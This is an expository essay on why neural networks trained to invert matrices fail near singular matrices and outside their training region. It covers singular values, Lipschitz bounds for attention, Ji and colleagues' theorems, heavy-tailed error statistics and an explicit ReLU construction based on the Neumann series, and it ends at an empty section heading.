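# Why neural networks trained on one region of inputs can fail on the rest: the case of matrix inversion

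## Background: learning to invert matrices from examples

The inverse of a square matrix M is the matrix M⁻¹ whose product with M, in either order, is the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged. Computing inverses, or solving the closely related systems of linear equations, is a basic task in scientific computing, and textbook methods do it well. Researchers have also built neural networks for this task since at least 1987, partly for speed. In *Rethinking Neural-based Matrix Inversion*, Ji, Wu and Xi (2025) point out that the textbook methods work mostly in sequence, whereas a network's arithmetic is easy to run in parallel. They also say that earlier neural methods typically work on matrices like those in their training data and perform much worse on others. Several different problems can cause this drop in performance, and matrix inversion is simple enough that we can tell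 them apart.

### A network as a fitted function

A trained network is a function. For 2×2 matrices, it takes the four entries of M and returns four numbers, a prediction P of the inverse. The simplest design is the ReLU network, which alternates between multiplying a list of numbers by a fixed matrix and adding a fixed vector, and replacing each number z in the result with max(0, z). With a single intermediate ("hidden") layer, the whole function is W₂ max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where x is the list of entries of M. The entries of W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are the weights. The design's function class is the set of all functions it can compute as the weights vary.

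Training picks one member of that class. *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Neural Networks and Parametric PDEs* (Kutyniok, Petersen and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual scheme. The training data are pairs of input and correct output, sampled independently from a probability distribution. A loss function compares each prediction with the correct output, and the learning procedure looks for the function in the class with the smallest total loss over the sampled pairs. The aim, however, is a small expected loss over the whole distribution, and even this expected loss counts only inputs that the distribution can produce.

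Whoever builds the training set for matrix inversion chooses the distribution of matrices. For example, the set might consist of 2×2 matrices whose entries are drawn uniformly between −10 and 10. The training region, the set of inputs from which the examples come, is then a box in the four-dimensional space of all 2×2 matrices. If the entries of the test matrices cluster near zero, there is a distribution shift, because some inputs have become more common and others rarer, but every test matrix still lies in the box. With test entries near 20, the network has to extrapolate, which means predicting at inputs outside the training region.

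The distinction matters because people call both "distribution shift". *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) uses the same engineering datasets to test each kind. The soft version makes some rows of data more likely than others to be in the training set. The hard version trains on the rows where some variable is below a threshold and tests on the rest. In the five datasets where that variable is an input, every test prediction is an extrapolation. By contrast, in a dataset of gas-sensor readings, at most 1.6% of the test points fall outside the training range on any single feature, but winter conditions and ageing sensors change what a given reading means. A given matrix always has the same inverse, so a change in the right answer cannot explain a failure outside the training region.

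Extrapolation is first a problem of missing information, whatever network is used. The training distribution determines the correct outputs only up to sets of probability zero, as *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) makes precise, and everything outside the training region is such a set. The task is therefore ill-posed without an assumption that links the training region to the rest, which is the starting point of *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025).

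### What universal approximation promises

The claim that neural networks can approximate anything rests on the universal approximation theorem, which is narrower than that claim. Let K be a compact set of inputs, meaning one that is bounded and contains its own boundary, let f be a continuous function on K, and let ε > 0 be any tolerance. Then some network with one sufficiently wide hidden layer differs from f by less than ε at every point of K. In 1989 George Cybenko proved the version for S-shaped activation functions that *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) presents. Later authors extended it to a broad range of non-polynomial activations, including ReLU. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the result as an "expressive baseline", which seems right because the theorem guarantees that a good network exists but not that training will find it.

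The theorem also guarantees nothing about inputs outside K. Its usual versions for functions on the whole space guarantee accuracy only on one compact set at a time, and *Noncompact uniform universal approximation* (2023) notes that they allow errors that grow exponentially, or faster, with the size of the input.

The theorem requires a compact set of inputs. Inversion is continuous on the set of invertible matrices with entries between −10 and 10, but this set is not compact because it is not closed. A sequence of invertible matrices can converge to a singular matrix, which has no inverse. The theorem therefore does not apply, and its conclusion fails on this set for the common network designs. The theorem does apply to inversion on any compact set that contains no singular matrix.

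### The formula, and how far a matrix is from having no inverse

An exact formula for the inverse exists:

M⁻¹ = adj(M) / det(M)

Here det(M) is the determinant, a number that is zero exactly when M is singular. The entries of the adjugate adj(M) are, up to sign, determinants of the smaller matrices formed by deleting one row and one column of M. Determinants are polynomials in the entries of M, so each entry of the inverse is one polynomial divided by another, and only the division causes difficulty.

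Here (a b; c d) denotes the 2×2 matrix with top row a, b and bottom row c, d. Its determinant is ad − bc and its adjugate is (d −b; −c a). For example, Ji and colleagues use the matrix M = (2 2; 2 3) in their experiments. Its determinant is 6 − 4 = 2, its adjugate is (3 −2; −2 2), and its inverse is (1.5 −1; −1 1). If the bottom-right entry is lowered from 3 to 2.01, the determinant drops to 0.02 and the inverse becomes (100.5 −100; −100 100). At exactly 2, the determinant is 0 and there is no inverse. At 1.99, the determinant is −0.02 and the inverse is (−99.5 100; 100 −100). Lowering that one entry from 2.01 to 1.99 therefore changes every entry of the inverse by 200.

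The singular values of a matrix M determine exactly how large its inverse is. M maps the unit sphere to an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes. The largest, σ_max, is the greatest factor by which M stretches any vector, also called the spectral norm ‖M‖. The smallest, σ_min, is the least such factor. Since M⁻¹ reverses the map, its greatest stretch factor is the reciprocal of M's least, so ‖M⁻¹‖ = 1/σ_min. MathWorks' *what is the condition number of a matrix* (2017) gives the full derivation.

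The smallest singular value has a second meaning. Gnazzo, Guglielmi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured distance to singularity as a nonlinear system of equations*, recall the classical result that σ_min equals the distance from M to the nearest singular matrix. To reach a singular matrix at that distance, take the direction that M stretches least and subtract just enough to flatten it to zero. No smaller change Δ can succeed: every unit vector still has length at least σ_min − ‖Δ‖ after M + Δ acts on it, and that is more than zero. Putting the two facts together,

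‖M⁻¹‖ = 1/σ_min = 1/(distance from M to the singular set).

This is an equality, not just a bound. For (2 2; 2 3) the singular values are about 4.56 and 0.44, so a change of size 0.44 can make the matrix singular, and the inverse has norm 2.28. The nearest singular matrix is roughly (1.73 2.21; 2.21 2.83). If the perturbed matrix has to keep a prescribed pattern, such as zeros in certain places, the nearest singular matrix with that pattern may be farther away. Finding it is a much harder problem, which Gnazzo and colleagues set out to solve.

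The condition number κ(M) = σ_max/σ_min is a relative version of the same idea, since 1/κ is the distance to the singular set divided by the norm of M. It measures how strongly inversion magnifies relative errors. Lecture slides from the University of Pisa give the example (1 1; 1 1.00001), whose condition number is about 400,000. If M is this matrix, changing y by less than one part in a million changes the solution of Mx = y by 14%.

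A matrix can be difficult by one measure, its distance from the singular set, and easy by another, its condition number. For example, 0.001·I has condition number 1, the best possible, but it lies within 0.001 of the singular set and its inverse has norm 1000. The distance determines how large the outputs must be for a network that outputs the entries of the inverse. The condition number affects whether a small relative error in those outputs is good enough.

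### Two ways to score a prediction

There are two natural ways to measure how well P approximates the inverse of M. The inverse error, ‖P − M⁻¹‖, is the distance from P to the true inverse. The residual error, ‖PM − I‖, is the distance from the product PM to the identity. Both are zero exactly when P = M⁻¹, but otherwise they can differ, because PM − I = (P − M⁻¹)M and multiplying by M can enlarge or shrink the error.

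Take M = (100 0; 0 0.01), which has condition number 10,000 and inverse (0.01 0; 0 100). Suppose the network returns P = (0.02 0; 0 100). The inverse error is 0.01, only one part in ten thousand of the norm of the inverse. But PM = (2 0; 0 1), so the residual error is 1, the same as for the zero matrix. Conversely, P = (0.01 0; 0 101) has an inverse error of 1 but a residual error of only 0.01.

A relative inverse error of e allows a residual error of up to κ·e, and the first prediction above reaches that limit. *Linear algebra with transformers* (2021) tests transformers on 5×5 matrices, and most of the failures follow the same pattern, in that the prediction is close to the inverse but its product with the input is far from the identity. Which measure matters depends on how the prediction will be used. Computing an accurate x = Py requires a small inverse error, while using P to cancel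 M requires a small residual. A claim that a network "inverts matrices to within 1%" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which error was measured.

### The shape of the singular set

The singular matrices are the solutions of one polynomial equation, det(M) = 0, in the n² entries of M. They form a surface with one dimension fewer than the space of all n × n matrices. This surface has measure zero, so a matrix with entries drawn at random from a continuous distribution is singular with probability zero. Ji and colleagues therefore leave singular matrices out of their datasets without loss of generality. The singular set still matters, because the matrices within a distance ε of it fill a layer of positive volume, and some random draws fall in that layer.

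Fixing two entries of a 2×2 matrix makes the set of singular matrices easier to picture. If the top row is 1, 2, the singular matrices (1 2; c d) form the line d = 2c in the plane of the remaining two entries. If the diagonal entries are 1 and 2, the singular matrices (1 b; c 2) form the hyperbola bc = 2. Any multiple of a singular matrix is also singular, so the full set extends from the zero matrix to infinity, and every ball around zero contains some of it. A training region that avoids the set therefore cannot surround zero. An open ball around an invertible matrix A avoids the set exactly when its radius is no more than the smallest singular value of A.

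The singular set also works as a wall. The determinant varies continuously with the entries, so any continuous path from a matrix with positive determinant to one with negative determinant must pass through zero on the way. Within each side there is no further obstruction. Kerner, Pedersen and Ruas (2017), in *Lipschitz Normal Embeddings in the Space of Matrices*, give the full decomposition: invertible real n×n matrices form exactly two connected pieces, one for each sign of the determinant. (With complex entries the wall disappears, because a path in the complex numbers can go around zero.)

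Symmetric matrices, which equal their mirror image across the diagonal, are a common choice of training data, and the invertible ones divide more finely. A symmetric matrix has n real eigenvalues, the factors by which it scales vectors along certain perpendicular directions. These too vary continuously, and none can change sign without passing through zero, where the matrix is singular. The number of negative eigenvalues therefore stays constant along any path of invertible symmetric matrices. This number can be anything from 0 to n, which gives n + 1 pieces. In 1966, Schneider proved the same count for Hermitian matrices, the complex counterpart of symmetric matrices, in *Topological Aspects of Sylvester's Theorem on the Inertia of Hermitian Matrices*, and remarked that this elementary result did not seem to be in the literature.

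The invertible 2×2 symmetric matrices (a b; b c) form three pieces, separated by the double cone ac = b² in three-dimensional space. Matrices with two positive eigenvalues fill the inside of one half of the cone, those with two negative eigenvalues fill the inside of the other, and those with one of each lie outside both. The matrices I and −I are inside opposite halves, so every path between them through symmetric matrices passes through a singular one. But both have determinant 1, and a gradual half-turn connects them through invertible matrices that are not all symmetric. The number of pieces grows with matrix size. The invertible 16×16 symmetric matrices form seventeen, and a training set of matrices with only positive eigenvalues, however large, covers part of one.

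### The smallest case, and why inversion makes a good test

Much of what goes wrong in learning to invert matrices already goes wrong for 1×1 matrices. A 1×1 matrix is a number x, and its inverse is 1/x. The singular set is the point 0, the distance to it is |x|, and the invertible matrices form two pieces, the positive and the negative numbers, as nLab's *general linear group* notes.

Suppose the training region is the interval from 1 to 2. The straight line 1.5 − 0.5x, which any ReLU network can compute, stays within 0.09 of 1/x on that interval. Outside the interval, the line gives −0.5 instead of 0.25 at x = 4, 1.45 instead of 10 at x = 0.1 (closer to the singular point), and 2 instead of −1 at x = −1 (on the other side of the singular point). By the universal approximation theorem, a wider network could bring the error on the interval as close to zero as one likes, but the theorem does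 not bound the error at the three points outside it.

Failures like these are hard to study in most learning problems. Outside the range of the data, there may be no agreed right answer, or finding it may take an expensive experiment, and nobody can say in advance which inputs should be difficult. For matrix inversion, the formula gives the right answer for every invertible matrix, in exact arithmetic if necessary. (Elimination is more practical for large matrices, since the determinant of a 16×16 matrix written out in full has about 21 trillion terms.) Training examples are very easy to generate by drawing matrices and inverting them with a standard method. The smallest singular value shows exactly which matrices are difficult and how large the inverse of each must be.

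So when a network does well in its training region and badly elsewhere, we can hope to answer two separate questions. Does the function class contain a function that is correct everywhere? If so, would training on examples from one region find it, when so many other functions fit those examples equally well?

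## Why common networks cannot match the inverse near singular matrices

For the network designs in common use, no choice of weights gives the right inverse everywhere. The function 1/x is a simple example. Suppose a network's output F(x) stays between −1000 and 1000 for all x between −1 and 1. At x = 0.0005 the right answer is 2000, so the network is off by at least 1000, and at x = 0.00001 it is off by at least 99,000. A network whose outputs can reach a million fails in the same way closer to zero.

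Ji and colleagues prove this as theorems about matrices. Their proofs use the fact that the outputs of common networks stay bounded on any bounded set of inputs, while the inverse grows without bound near a singular matrix.

### Lipschitz functions, and why attention is not one

A function f is Lipschitz if there is a constant K such that ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y. The smallest such K is its Lipschitz constant. The function 1/x is not Lipschitz on the positive numbers. Between x = 0.01 and x = 0.02 its value drops from 100 to 50, a drop 5,000 times as large as the change in x. Between 0.001 and 0.002 the factor is 500,000.

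ReLU networks are Lipschitz. Multiplying by a matrix W has Lipschitz constant σ_max(W), the spectral norm of W, and max(0, z) has constant 1. Composing functions gives a constant no larger than the product of their constants, so the network's constant is at most the product of the spectral norms of its weight matrices. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) starts from this standard fact and shows that it does not hold for transformers.

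The problem is the attention layer, which replaces each item in a list with a weighted average of all the items, with weights that depend on the items. In the simplest case the items are numbers x₁, …, x_N. The i-th output is the sum of P_ij·x_j over j, where the weight P_ij is proportional to exp(a·x_i·x_j), the weights for each i add up to 1, and a is a trained number. Kim and colleagues take the derivative of the i-th output with respect to x_i at x_i = 0, where all the weights equal 1/N. This derivative is a times the variance of the list, plus 1/N. For the list 0, s, −s with a = 1, the variance is 2s²/3, so the derivative is 67 when s = 10 and 6,667 when s = 100. It grows without limit as s increases, so no single K bounds it for every s.

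Attention is Lipschitz if its inputs are bounded. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) shows that for lists of n vectors, each of length at most R, the Lipschitz constant is at most C√n, where C depends on R and the layer's weights.

Ji and colleagues also give residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, as a design that is not Lipschitz. This is not true in general, because if g has Lipschitz constant K, then x + g(x) has Lipschitz constant at most 1 + K. But attention alone is enough reason to consider a class wider than Lipschitz networks.

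### The wider class, and what its definition lets in

Ji and colleagues call a function f *polynomial Lipschitz* if

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ Σ f_i(‖x‖, ‖y‖)·‖x − y‖^i, with i running from 0 to some fixed number,

where each f_i is a polynomial in the two norms. The function x² is a simple example. It is not Lipschitz, but |x² − y²| = |x + y|·|x − y| ≤ (|x| + |y|)·|x − y|, which has the required form. More generally, a function belongs to the class if its derivatives grow no faster than a polynomial in ‖x‖. To see this, move from y to x in a straight line. Every point on the way has norm at most ‖x‖ + ‖y‖, which bounds the derivative along the line, and the total change is at most that bound times ‖x − y‖. Attention qualifies because the variance in its derivative is at most quadratic in the inputs.

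The definition admits far more than this, because its sum starts at i = 0. The i = 0 term is f₀(‖x‖, ‖y‖), with no factor that shrinks as x approaches y. If ‖f(x)‖ ≤ p(‖x‖) for some polynomial p, then ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ p(‖x‖) + p(‖y‖), which is an allowed f₀. Conversely, setting y = 0 in the definition shows that every function in the class grows at most polynomially. So the class consists of exactly the functions with at most polynomial growth, including discontinuous ones such as the step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at zero and the function that is 1 at every rational number and 0 elsewhere.

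This may not be a misprint. Ji and colleagues say that their class generalises Hölder continuity, which requires ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K‖x − y‖^α for some α between 0 and 1, but the class does so only if the sum includes the i = 0 term. For example, √|x| is Hölder continuous with α = 1/2, but a sum starting at i = 1 would exclude it because near zero it rises faster than any fixed multiple of |x|.

Composition is easy to check once we know what the class is. If ‖g(x)‖ ≤ q(‖x‖) and ‖f(z)‖ ≤ p(‖z‖), where p and q are polynomials with non-negative coefficients, then ‖f(g(x))‖ ≤ p(q(‖x‖)), and a polynomial of a polynomial is a polynomial. Placing the outputs of two such functions side by side also keeps the growth polynomial. A network assembled from layers in the class is therefore in the class, however many layers it has. (With a sum starting at i = 1 this would still hold, though the proof takes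 a few more lines.)

The theorems use membership in the class only to conclude that the function is locally bounded, meaning that its outputs stay bounded on every bounded set of inputs. The proofs do not use smoothness or polynomial growth. The theorems therefore also apply to a network with an exponential activation function, which can grow faster than every polynomial but is still locally bounded. They apply to any network that is continuous on the whole space of matrices, because a continuous function is bounded on every closed ball. For attention, the argument does not require continuity, because the output is an average of vectors and is never longer than the longest of them.

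A network can match the inverse near singular matrices only if its outputs grow without limit near some finite input. Division can produce such outputs if the denominator can approach zero while the numerator does not. Adding layers does not help, and neither do units that multiply their inputs, since products of bounded numbers are bounded.

Some divisions are harmless, however. Attention weights are computed by dividing by a sum of exponentials, which is never zero. Transformers also have normalisation layers, which rescale each vector by its own length or spread. Castin and colleagues describe the two common versions, LayerNorm and RMSNorm, whose outputs lie on a fixed ellipsoid. For a single number x, RMSNorm computes x/|x| times a constant, which jumps at zero but never exceeds that constant in size. Such a layer is discontinuous but locally bounded, so the theorems still cover it.

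### How fast the inverse grows

For 1/x the growth near the singular point needs no proof. For matrices, Ji and colleagues take a singular matrix A₀ of rank n − 1, meaning one that sends only a single line of vectors to zero. They show that every invertible A close enough to A₀ satisfies

‖A⁻¹‖ > C/‖A − A₀‖

with a positive constant C that depends on A₀.

The equality ‖A⁻¹‖ = 1/(distance from A to the singular set) gives a slightly stronger result. Since A₀ is singular, that distance is at most ‖A − A₀‖, so ‖A⁻¹‖ is at least 1/‖A − A₀‖ in the spectral norm. This bound holds for a singular A₀ of any rank and for every invertible A, however far from A₀. Ji and colleagues use norms computed from the individual entries, but any two norms on n × n matrices differ by at most a constant factor, which can be absorbed into C.

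Take the singular matrix A₀ = (2 2; 2 2) and the invertible matrix A = (2 2; 2 2.01). The distance between them is 0.01, so A⁻¹ has norm at least 100. Its actual norm is about 200, because another singular matrix is about half as far from A.

### A bad matrix, and a small region of bad matrices

Theorem 3.7 combines the two facts. Suppose the set of matrices to invert contains a ball large enough to include a singular matrix. Then for every polynomial Lipschitz function F and every threshold E, some invertible matrix A in the set has ‖A⁻¹ − F(A)‖ > E.

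The proof repeats the calculation for 1/x. Let B be a bound on ‖F‖ in a ball around a singular matrix A₀. Any invertible A in that ball with ‖A − A₀‖ < 1/(E + B) has an inverse of norm greater than E + B. Since F(A) has norm at most B, the error exceeds E. A ball is "large enough" if its radius exceeds the smallest singular value of its centre.

In the theorem, we fix the network first and then find a matrix on which it fails. The theorem does not apply if we first fix a set of matrices that keep some minimum distance from the singular set.

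Theorem 3.8 extends the failure from one matrix to a region of positive volume. For any k > 0 and any E, there is a region on which the average of ‖A⁻¹ − F(A)‖^k exceeds E. For 1/x, with |F| ≤ B near zero, take the interval from −ε to ε with ε at most 1/(2B). Every error there is at least 1/ε − B ≥ 1/(2ε), so the average k-th power is at least (1/(2ε))^k, which we can make as large as we like by shrinking ε. The matrix version uses a ball of radius ε around A₀ in the same way. (The published proof says that an integral over this ball diverges as ε goes to zero. For k < n² the integral actually shrinks, and what grows is the integral divided by the volume of the ball.)

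Theorem 3.8 does not determine whether the average error over all matrices is large, because the region in the theorem depends on the network and can be tiny. A function can have a huge average on a tiny region and a modest average overall. For instance, the average of 1/√|x| between −ε and ε is 2/√ε, which goes to infinity as ε shrinks to 0, but its average between −1 and 1 is only 2.

### The expected error over all matrices

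Theorem 3.9 shows that, under the same assumptions, the expected value of ‖A⁻¹ − F(A)‖^k over the whole set is infinite for every k > n².

For 1/x, this comes down to the integral of 1/|x|^k near zero, which is infinite when k ≥ 1. For matrices, Ji and colleagues measure the distance r to the single singular matrix A₀. The space has n² dimensions, so a thin shell at distance r has volume proportional to r^(n²−1), and the error there is at least a constant divided by r. The expected k-th power is then at least a constant times

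∫ r^(n²−1−k) dr, taken from 0 to ε,

which is infinite when k > n². It is also infinite when k = n², since the integrand is then 1/r.

Researchers rarely use such high powers. For 2×2 matrices the theorem applies only from the fourth power up, and for 5×5 matrices only from the twenty-fifth. The usual training loss is mean squared error, k = 2, which the theorem covers only for 1×1 matrices. Ji and colleagues list as a limitation that they cannot show that the expected error over a general set must be large.

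The singular n×n matrices form a surface of codimension one, meaning it has one dimension fewer than the space around it. The matrices within ε of this surface fill a volume proportional to ε, while those within ε of a single matrix fill a volume proportional to ε^(n²). So if near-singular matrices are not artificially rare, the relevant integral behaves like that of 1/x near zero, which diverges, whatever the size of the matrix. The proof of Theorem 3.9 misses this because it uses the distance to one singular matrix instead of the distance to the whole surface.

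We can make this exact by changing one entry at a time. The bottom-right entry of the inverse of (2 2; 2 t) is 2/(2t − 4) = 1/(t − 2), which is 1/x with x = t − 2. The same thing happens at any size. Take a singular A₀ of rank n − 1. Because of its rank, we can delete one row and one column and be left with a smaller matrix whose determinant is not zero. Let t be the entry where that row and column cross, and hold all the other entries fixed. The determinant of the full matrix is then linear in t, so it equals c(t − t*), where t* is the value that makes the matrix singular and c is, up to sign, the smaller determinant. The adjugate has c in the mirror-image position. Dividing adjugate by determinant, that entry of the inverse is

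c / (c(t − t*)) = 1/(t − t*).

Now let F be any locally bounded function, with entries of size at most B near A₀. When |t − t*| < 1/(2B), the error in this one entry is at least 1/(2|t − t*|), and the integral of its k-th power over t is infinite for every k ≥ 1. If we move the other n² − 1 entries slightly, c stays away from zero and t* moves only slightly, so the integral over t is still infinite. This holds for a set of settings with positive volume. Hence, if the probability density of the test matrices is at least some ρ > 0 on a ball around A₀, then

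E‖A⁻¹ − F(A)‖^k = ∞ for every k ≥ 1.

Every network without a suitable division has infinite mean absolute error and infinite mean squared error, whatever its weights. Any ball that contains a singular matrix also contains one of rank n − 1, so the condition holds for entries drawn uniformly between −10 and 10 and for Gaussian entries.

The condition on the density matters because if the density falls to zero near the singular set in proportion to |det A|^p, the integral becomes that of |x|^(p−k), and the argument gives an infinite value only when k ≥ p + 1. The argument also does not apply to finite sets of matrices. For example, an invertible matrix with integer entries has a determinant of at least 1 in absolute value, so if an invertible 2×2 matrix has integer entries between −10 and 10, the entries of its inverse also lie between −10 and 10. A continuous function can match the inverse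 exactly on all such matrices.

The infinite averages are averages of the inverse error. The residual error ‖F(A)A − I‖ need not be large near the singular set, since returning the zero matrix always gives a residual error of 1. But it cannot be small there either. If B now bounds ‖F(A)‖ and v is the unit vector that A shrinks most, then F(A)Av − v has length at least 1 − Bσ_min(A), which is close to 1 near the singular set.

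The mean residual error over a bounded region can even be made arbitrarily small. For 1/x, take the continuous function that equals 1/x when |x| ≥ δ and x/δ² when |x| < δ. Its residual error is at most 1 between −δ and δ and zero elsewhere. Treating the singular values of a matrix in the same way gives a continuous function of the matrix, which a large enough network can approximate on any box of inputs. As δ shrinks and the network grows, the mean residual error goes to zero, but the mean inverse error remains infinite.

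### How often near-singular matrices turn up

Demmel (1988), in *The probability that a numerical analysis problem is difficult*, used the geometry of the set of singular matrices to find how far a random matrix typically lies from it. For real matrices A distributed uniformly over the sphere where the squared entries add up to 1, he derived upper and lower bounds on the probability that ‖A⁻¹‖ is at least x. Both bounds are proportional to 1/x for large x.

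Edelman then found the exact distribution in *On the Distribution of a Scaled Condition Number*. For every fixed size n, the probability density of ‖A⁻¹‖ falls off like 1/x² for large x. The mean is infinite because x times this density falls off like 1/x, whose integral diverges. This agrees with the codimension argument for k = 1.

Edelman's result for complex matrices supports this explanation. With complex entries, det(A) = 0 amounts to two real equations, so the singular set has codimension two and the matrices within ε of it should fill a volume proportional to ε². The probability that ‖A⁻¹‖ is at least x falls faster than for real matrices, approximately as n(n² − 1)/x². The mean of ‖A⁻¹‖ is therefore finite, but the mean of its square is infinite.

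For independent standard Gaussian entries, the problem reduces to 1/x even more directly. Each column of A⁻¹ is perpendicular to all rows of A but one, and its dot product with that row is 1. Its length is therefore 1/d, where d is the distance from that row to the span of the others. *From the Littlewood-Offord problem to the Circular Law* (2008) uses the resulting identity that the sum of 1/d² over the rows equals the sum of 1/σ² over the singular values. If we fix the other rows, d is the size of the Gaussian row's component in one fixed direction, so it is distributed as |g| for a standard Gaussian number g. This is true at every matrix size, and the mean of 1/|g| is infinite.

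He and Cheng (2026), in *The smallest singular value of a random sign matrix*, give a short derivation of the exact law for Gaussian matrices. In terms of σ_min it reads

P(σ_min ≤ ε) = 1 − e^(−nε²/2)·E[e^(−ε|z|)],

where |z| is the length of a vector of n independent standard Gaussian numbers. For small ε this is close to ε times the mean of |z|, which is slightly less than √n. So near-singular matrices become more common with size, but only slowly.

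Much of the recent work on other distributions of the entries gives upper bounds on how common near-singular matrices can be. *On the Spielman-Teng Conjecture (2024)* covers independent entries with mean 0, variance 1 and tails no heavier than Gaussian ones. The bound is again proportional to ε, apart from a term that is exponentially small in n. He and Cheng sharpen it for sign matrices, whose entries are all 1 or −1. Upper bounds like these cannot show that an average is infinite. For sign matrices, the average over the invertible ones is finite, because He and Cheng's argument shows that every invertible n × n sign matrix has a smallest singular value of at least 1/n^(n−1).

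Edelman and Sutton prove in *Tails of Condition Number Distributions* that the probability of a square Gaussian matrix having a condition number κ above x is less than C/x, and close to C/x when x is large. The constant C is 2 for 2×2 matrices and about 5.8 for 4×4 matrices, so about 0.2% and 0.6% of them, respectively, have a condition number above 1000. A typical matrix has a much smaller condition number. *Condition Numbers of Gaussian Random Matrices* gives an upper bound of ln n + 2.258 on the average of ln κ for n×n matrices.

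### A few matrices decide the test score

Every actual test set is finite, so its average error is a finite number. But that number may tell us little about the network.

By He and Cheng's formula, about half the matrices in a test set of 10,000 Gaussian 2×2 matrices have an inverse of norm below about 2.3. The probability that the norm exceeds a large x is about 1.25/x, so we expect one matrix in the set to have an inverse of norm above 12,500. If a network is perfect on the other 9,999 matrices but returns a matrix of ordinary norm for this one, its squared error on this one is at least about 156 million, and its mean squared error over the whole set is more than 15,000.

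A larger test set does not help. Among a million matrices, we expect one to have an inverse with norm above 1.25 million, which alone contributes about 1.6 million to the mean squared error. The mean squared error grows roughly in proportion to the number of test matrices. It also varies widely between test sets of the same size. About one in ten sets of 10,000 matrices includes a matrix whose inverse has norm above 125,000, which raises the mean squared error to more than 1.5 million.

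Leaving out all matrices within δ of the singular set makes the expected error finite, but its value then depends on δ. For a fixed network whose outputs stay moderate near the singular set, each tenfold reduction in δ adds a roughly constant amount to the mean absolute error and multiplies the mean squared error by about ten. Mean squared errors reported with different cut-offs, or with none, are therefore not comparable. The median error, or the share of matrices with an error below some tolerance, does not have this problem. A plot of the error against σ_min would be even more informative.

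The same difficulty affects training, because with squared error and no cut-off, every locally bounded network has an infinite expected loss. The expected loss therefore can't be used to compare networks. The loss on a finite training set can, but the comparison depends mostly on the networks' errors on a few near-singular examples.

### Where the argument stops

These theorems hold for every choice of weights, so they apply even to a network trained on matrices from the whole space with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. They establish that the function class cannot represent the inverse, or anything uniformly close to it, on a region that reaches the singular set.

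They also concern only matrices very close to singular. For any box of matrices and any δ > 0, the universal approximation theorem still guarantees a network as accurate as we like on every matrix in the box that is at least δ from the singular set. For Gaussian 2×2 matrices and δ = 0.001, this distance condition excludes about one matrix in 800.

A smaller δ requires a larger Lipschitz constant. To be right at both x = −0.001 and x = 0.001, a network must go from −1000 to 1000 over a distance of 0.002, so its Lipschitz constant must be at least a million. For a ReLU network, the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices must also be at least a million. Five weight matrices of spectral norm 16 would just meet this requirement. Each tenfold reduction in δ raises the required Lipschitz constant a hundredfold.

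The argument does not apply far from the singular set. The matrix 100·I is at distance 100 from the nearest singular matrix. Its inverse, 0.01·I, is small, and the inverse changes slowly for matrices near 100·I. A network trained on matrices close to I may still get this inverse badly wrong. Similarly, the straight line that fits 1/x well between 1 and 2 fails at x = 4. The singular point at 0 does not explain that error, because many ReLU networks are accurate both on that interval and at 4.

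## What a network can learn in a region away from singular matrices

The universal approximation theorem guarantees that some network can invert matrices accurately on any closed and bounded set that contains no singular matrix, but it does not bound the network's size. Kutyniok and colleagues bound the size for one such set by constructing the network explicitly. They wanted to solve families of differential equations in which each setting of the physical parameters leads to a different system of linear equations.

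### Inversion by adding up powers

For a number a between −1 and 1, 1/(1 − a) = 1 + a + a² + a³ + …. The same identity holds for any matrix A with spectral norm below 1:

(I − A)⁻¹ = I + A + A² + A³ + …

If ‖A‖ < 1, where A = I − M, the inverse of M equals the Neumann series I + A + A² + ⋯. For the 1×1 matrix M = 0.5, A is also 0.5, and the partial sums 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, … approach the inverse, which is 2. Stopping after the term A^m leaves an error of at most ‖A‖^(m+1)/(1 − ‖A‖).

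Kutyniok and colleagues assume that ‖A‖ ≤ 1 − δ for some δ between 0 and 1. M then lies in a ball of radius 1 − δ around the identity I. The nearest singular matrix to I is at distance 1, so every M in the ball is at least δ away from any singular matrix. As δ shrinks, the ball grows towards the largest one around I that contains no singular matrices.

A partial sum needs only additions and multiplications. A ReLU network can add exactly, but because it is piecewise linear it can only approximate the product of two of its inputs. The construction starts with squares, using a method of Dmitry Yarotsky's. Let g be the function that rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Between 0 and 1 it equals 2max(0, x) − 4max(0, x − ½), so two ReLU units compute it. Applying g to its own output gives a sawtooth with two teeth, applying it again gives four teeth,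 and so on. If g_s denotes s applications, then

x² ≈ x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − … − g_n(x)/4ⁿ.

At x = 0.3, the first three sawtooth values are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, and the formula gives 0.3 − 0.15 − 0.05 − 0.00625 = 0.09375 instead of the exact 0.09. The graph of the right-hand side is made of straight lines joining points on the parabola spaced 1/2ⁿ apart, and its error is at most 1/4^(n+1). Each extra sawtooth takes a few more units and divides the maximum error by four.

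The network computes products from squares, using xz = ((x + z)² − (x − z)²)/4. Multiplying two d×d matrices in the ordinary way takes d³ products of numbers, which the network computes in parallel and then sums. An error of at most ε/d² in each product keeps the error of the whole matrix below ε. The network squares A repeatedly to get A², A⁴, A⁸ and so on, and multiplies these to get the other powers, for example A¹³ = A⁸·A⁴·A. The last layer adds up the powers.

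The result is their Theorem 3.8. For an error ε below 1/4, let

m = log₂(0.5εδ) / log₂(1 − δ), rounded up.

Then there is a ReLU network whose output is within ε of (I − A)⁻¹, in the spectral norm, for every d×d matrix A with ‖A‖ ≤ 1 − δ. It has at most

C·log₂m·(log₂(1/ε) + log₂m + log₂d) layers

and at most

C·m·(log₂m)²·d³·(log₂(1/ε) + log₂m + log₂d) non-zero weights,

where the constant C does not depend on d, ε or δ. With this m, cutting off the series costs at most ε/2, which leaves the other half for the inexact products. The theorem bounds the inverse error, but the residual error is also small, because M has norm below 2 on this ball and the residual error is therefore below 2ε.

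### The price of coming close to a singular matrix

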